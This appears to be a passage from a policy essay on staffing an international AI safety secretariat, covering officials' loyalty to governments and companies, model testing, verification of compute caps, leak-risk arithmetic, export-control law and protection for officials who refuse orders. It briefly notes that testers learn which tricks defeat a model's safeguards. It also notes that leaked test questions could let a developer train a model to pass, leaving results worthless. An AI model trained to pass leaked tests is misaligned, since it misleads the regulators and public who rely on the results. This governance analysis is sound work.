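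Sorting by function also helps with staffing, because the damage a disloyal official can do depends on what the official can see. Three jobs recur in the proposals: summarising public science, testing models, and verifying limits on computing or training.

### What staff would see in each job

People who summarise public science see drafts and one another's comments. A disloyal official could send home an early draft or soften a paragraph, as Soviet officials did with UN papers. Other experts can catch the softened paragraph by reading the studies, and a leaked draft becomes public within months anyway. Neither act would reveal a state secret, though governments may still fight over the wording.

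Model testing is more delicate. A developer might let the secretariat query an unreleased model over a secure connection. The testers would then learn how capable it is, perhaps months before competitors do, and which tricks defeat its safeguards. They can do a great deal without the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. If they also held the weights, a rival could get the whole model from a single leak.

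Testers also know the test questions, which the developer would like to have. An official who sent them to a company at home could let it train its model to pass, and the results would then be worthless without anyone noticing. So secrets can leak in both directions. When a Chinese model is being tested, an American official might pass on what it can do, and a Chinese official might warn the developer about the questions.

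Suppose a treaty capped the computing that anyone may use to train one model. To verify the cap, inspectors would count chips, read power meters and check seals at data centres, and much of this needs no access to code. A site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations for one training run, inspectors would know that the site alone would need nearly four months of continuous work to reach it, without learning anything about how the model was built.

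But they would learn where the site is and how its owners guard it. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, no government will treat a list of coordinates as harmless. The sum also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. To find an undeclared data centre, inspectors would probably need satellite pictures or intelligence from governments, and would then face UNSCOM's problem of keeping the governments that help from gaining control. The obvious starting point would be Hans Blix's rule of taking intelligence and giving none back.

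### Comparing the staffing rules

The three jobs need different rules. People who walk through data centres need restrictions that would be pointless for people writing a literature review. The table shows a combination of rules that seems defensible.

| Rule | Summarising public science | Testing models | Verifying limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Short contracts and loans do little harm | Career staff for anyone who handles questions or results | Career staff for all inspectors |
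| Government consent | None | None for hiring; a developer's home state may object to a named tester | States may refuse named inspectors, up to a limit |
| Vetting | Published declarations of interests | Checks on finances and past employers | The same, plus a fair hearing on any government's allegations |
| Americans and Chinese | Both take part | Both design methods; neither tests the other's unreleased models | Neither inspects sites in either country |
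| Mixed teams | For drafting and review | For methods and for checking edited results | For methods and for checking edited results |
| Access | Open | Queries only, with no copies of weights | Measurements only, with no code |
| Protection of pay and residence | Ordinary UN terms | Guaranteed beyond the job | Guaranteed beyond the job |

Specialists on career contracts can fall behind in a field that changes as fast as AI. Someone who joined in 2020 and stopped doing research would know little about the models of 2026. Specialists on loan from governments or companies would bring fresh knowledge, but they would expect to return to their old employers. One compromise is to let them write tests and train inspectors without seeing any state's confidential results. The secretariat could also give its career officials paid time for research, which would cost money but keep their careers from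 depending on an outside employer.

If the secretariat does accept officials on loan from governments, applying the UN Administrative Tribunal's test for a real secondment would at least make each loan visible. Outsiders could then better judge which findings to doubt, although the officials themselves would be no more independent.

If states can refuse inspectors, there may be too few qualified people left. Suppose that 80 people who are neither American nor Chinese have the skills, and that the United States and China each refuse half of them. If the two governments choose independently, about 20 remain. If each refuses everyone the other accepts, nobody remains. Limiting each state to refusing perhaps a fifth of the list in any two-year period would leave at least 48 of the 80, even if no one was refused by both. The organisation might also publish how many people each state had refused,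 without naming them.

The American loyalty board is a poor model for vetting the secretariat's staff, because it tested loyalty to one country. But the secretariat would have no intelligence service and could not easily discover an official's secret relationship with one. Governments will have relevant information, though only some of it will be true. The experience of 1953 suggests that the secretariat should accept it only if the official can see and answer the substance of it, and if someone other than the accusing government decides the case. The secretariat would miss some genuine warnings this way, because intelligence agencies would rather protect a source than explain an allegation.

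### How many people can keep a secret

The more people who have access to secret information, the more likely a leak becomes. Let *p* be the chance that one person with access reports to their home government, and *n* the number of people with access. Nobody knows the real values. If each person acts independently, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

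| People with access | Chance that each reports home | Chance of at least one leak | Average number who report home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 1 |
| 4 | 5% | 19% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 25% | 68% | 1 |
| 20 | 25% | 99.7% | 5 |

If 20 people each have about a 5 per cent chance of reporting home, a leak is more likely than not. Cutting the list to four lowers the chance of a leak to 19 per cent. But if each of the four has a 25 per cent chance of reporting home, which is plausible given the American estimates for Soviet staff at the UN, a leak is slightly more likely than with the original 20. To keep the chance of a leak below 10 per cent with four people, each person's chance of reporting home could be no more than about 2.6 per cent, and no vetting system could show that anyone meets that standard.

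The formula assumes that people leak independently, which they don't if a government controls them. Suppose all 20 people come from one country, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its government orders them to report and they all obey. Each person still has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, as in the first row. The chance of at least one leak falls to 5 per cent, but if it happens, all 20 report at once. Cutting the list to four would not lower that chance, because the four would receive the same order.

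Where governments command their nationals, the risk of a leak depends on how many of those governments have someone on the list. If the United States and China each had a 25 per cent chance of giving the order, the chance of a leak to at least one of them would be about 44 per cent, whether the list held two people or two hundred. With Soviet staff at the UN, having one person on the list made disclosure nearly certain.

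Real cases would fall between the two models, since some officials would refuse an order to leak and others would leak without one. The comparison still helps in choosing a remedy. Limiting access to a few people works against officials who act on their own, for money or out of sympathy. It does little against a state that can pressure all its citizens on the staff. In that case, the organisation has to keep that state's nationals away from the material or make them harder to threaten.

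### Excluding Americans and Chinese

Applying the OPCW's rule for challenge inspections to AI would keep both American and Chinese inspectors out of data centres in either country. Barring only the rival's nationals would stop spying, but inspectors could still tip off sites in their own country, and Beijing would not trust an American inspector who found nothing wrong at an American site.

A secretariat without American or Chinese staff may miss things, because the United States and China train or employ a very large share of the people who understand frontier models. It may also be less neutral than it looks. China could see a British or Japanese inspector as an American ally, and the United States would see a Russian in much the same way, as an ally of China. Singaporeans, Brazilians and Swiss might be acceptable to both, but there are fewer of them, and some trained in Californian laboratories.

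Passports are also a poor guide to a person's ties to a state. The rule would admit a researcher who was born in Wuhan, works in Toronto and holds only Canadian citizenship, even though the Chinese authorities could still threaten her parents. It would exclude an American who has lived in Geneva for thirty years. Ignoring such differences makes the rule simple to apply but unfair to some good inspectors.

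The fairest way to apply the rule is to divide the work by access to secret material. American and Chinese staff could write the test methods together in public, so that each side can object if the other tries to rig them. Third-country officials would then apply the methods to the secret material. The secretariat would keep most of the two countries' expertise, and neither country would get the results first. This works less well when a test produces an unexpected result, because the people best able to interpret it may not be allowed to see it.

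### Two signatures on every finding

Another option is to put one American and one Chinese official on every case and publish nothing unless both sign. This is an attractive guard against bias because the two have good reason to look for each other's mistakes, while officials from friendly states might share a blind spot.

Having an American and a Chinese official share each file and sign its findings together is a much worse way to protect secrets, since it gives both governments a possible route to everything in the file. It also lets either government block findings it dislikes. If the evidence points to a violation in China, the Chinese official can decline to sign, and if it clears China, the American can. Only findings that neither government minds very much would survive. Khrushchev's troika had the same defect, though it included a neutral member and this arrangement does not.

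Letting the American and Chinese officials dissent would do less damage than giving each a veto. A third-country official would issue the finding, and the other two could each attach a reasoned objection. Readers could see any disagreement and judge the arguments. But both officials would still see the evidence, so this arrangement suits published tests better than confidential inspections.

Where the evidence has to stay secret, the two officials could sign the method in advance instead of the result. They might agree that the secretariat must report any chip count more than 2 per cent above the declared number as a discrepancy. Third-country inspectors would do the counting. Neither signatory would see the site or be able to change position after learning whom the count had embarrassed. This leaves officials very little discretion, which is one answer to the claim that no official is neutral.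 It works for counting chips but much less well for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because honest experts with the same data still disagree about that.

### Laws on sharing technology

Even if both governments trusted the staff, their laws could stop colleagues from sharing technical information. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a designer would need a licence to send a controlled chip design to China, they may also need one to show it to a Chinese colleague in California.

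US access rules depend on a person's citizenship or permanent residence, not their employer, so an oath to an international organisation does not change what that person may see. The rules exempt US permanent residents and people granted asylum in the United States. A Chinese official who had defected and received US asylum could therefore see material that a loyal international civil servant from China could not, and the Chinese government would notice the difference.

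China's Export Control Law of 2020 creates a similar barrier for Chinese staff. It covers the supply of controlled items by Chinese citizens and companies to foreign organisations and individuals, as well as shipments across the border. A Chinese engineer at the secretariat who explained a controlled process to a Brazilian colleague, as the job required, might be breaking Chinese law.

These laws hardly affect the summarising of public science, because the American rules exempt published information. Their effect on testing and verification depends largely on how each government classifies particular items, and the categories change too often for an organisation to plan its recruitment around them. In January 2025 the United States announced a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, and four months later a new administration said that it would not enforce the rule.

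The governments could write an exemption into the treaty and into their own laws. The American rules already make exceptions, with conditions, for official use by the IAEA and the OPCW. A broad exemption would be hard to get through Congress if Chinese nationals might benefit from it. Restricting access would avoid much of the problem, since an inspector who reads only a power meter and a chip count learns little that any government is likely to control. A tester who sees a model's answers but not its code also learns little of that kind, unless the answers contain sensitive material such as instructions for a weapon.

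Keeping American staff away from Chinese secrets, and Chinese staff away from American ones, would remove the most obvious legal conflicts, but an Indian or Brazilian official may also need a licence for some American technology. If a secretariat hired inspectors for their neutrality and only then found that half of them could not get access to what they had to inspect, it would lose several years.

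### The second loyalty, to companies

Article 100 of the UN Charter bars officials from taking instructions from companies as well as governments, but for most of the UN's history the main concern was governments. In AI, companies own the models and data centres and employ many of the experts, and an official may feel more loyal to the laboratory where they used to work than to their country.

International bodies on AI have already included people from companies. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, notes that some members of the new scientific panel come from the private sector. Wang Jian, one of its two Chinese members, founded the cloud-computing business of Alibaba, which also develops AI models. Such ties are reasonable on an advisory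 panel, because the companies know things that nobody else does and the members only give advice. They would disqualify someone from deciding whether Microsoft's or Alibaba's model has passed a test.

The organisation's budget can also tie staff to a donor. Magliveras reports that WAICO may accept money from corporations and individuals if its Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. The condition is sensible but hard to apply, because staff who know that a developer pays for their programme can work out what it would like without being told.

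An individual's strongest tie is often financial. Suppose a tester still owns $5 million of shares in her old company. If a favourable report on its new model raised their value by 1 per cent, she would gain $50,000. An unfavourable report on a competitor might have a similar effect. Selling the shares before she starts removes this motive. Barring her from testing her former employer's models for two years guards against bias from friendships and old grudges, but it would leave a small team short-staffed if most of its members came from the same three laboratories.

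The jobs testers take after leaving the secretariat are harder to regulate than the ones they held before joining. Leading laboratories can pay an experienced researcher several times what the UN pays its professional staff, so many testers will expect to go back. They can work out what a future employer would like, just as seconded officials could with their governments. For, say, a year after testers leave, the secretariat could forbid them to join a developer whose models they had tested, and continue to pay their salary. Without the pay, the rule would mostly deter applicants who were not already rich.

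Loyalty to a company and loyalty to a country don't always coincide. An American who left one American laboratory after a quarrel might be especially harsh on it and lenient towards its American rival. In a state-owned company, or one that depends heavily on a government's goodwill, the two loyalties do coincide, which was Ukraine's complaint about the Russian banker on the UN panel. A declaration of interests should therefore list employers, shares and promised jobs along with nationality. Outsiders can check most of these entries, but they can't check whether someone swore an oath sincerely.

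### Protecting officials who refuse

An official who refuses an instruction from their home government needs an income and somewhere to live, as the cases of Vladimir Yakimetz and the three Chinese reporters showed. An AI safety secretariat could guarantee several years' salary to any official who loses their post after defying a government, and could prevent staff from handing over their pension contributions to a government.

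Salary is harder to protect. The organisation can pay it into an account that only the official controls, but an official under pressure can withdraw the money and hand it over, as Soviet staff did every month. Regular confidential interviews, held away from colleagues of the same nationality, might reveal some cases, but they would also put the official at risk if the interviewer broke confidence.

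Only a state can grant residence, so the host country would have to promise permits that let officials and their families stay after the job ends, and travel papers for anyone whose government refused to renew a passport. If the headquarters were in New York or Shanghai, the host would be one of the two rivals, and its offer to protect the other's nationals would look like an invitation to defect. A country such as Switzerland or Singapore would be a better host, if it were willing to risk disputes with Washington and Beijing.

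Americans may need this protection too. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court and several of its judges, and Americans who kept working for the prosecutor risked criminal charges at home. Independent courts give citizens more ways to resist their government, and some of those affected sued. But an American inspector who reported a violation by an American company could no longer assume that the US government would accept the finding without retaliating.

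The organisation cannot protect an official's brother in Chengdu or mother in Ohio, so it may be too much to ask officials with family within a government's reach to defy that government openly. A rule that lets any official withdraw from a case without giving a reason would let them avoid both obeying and refusing. A government might use the rule to pull its nationals off awkward cases, but it would gain very little if an official from a third country took over each time.
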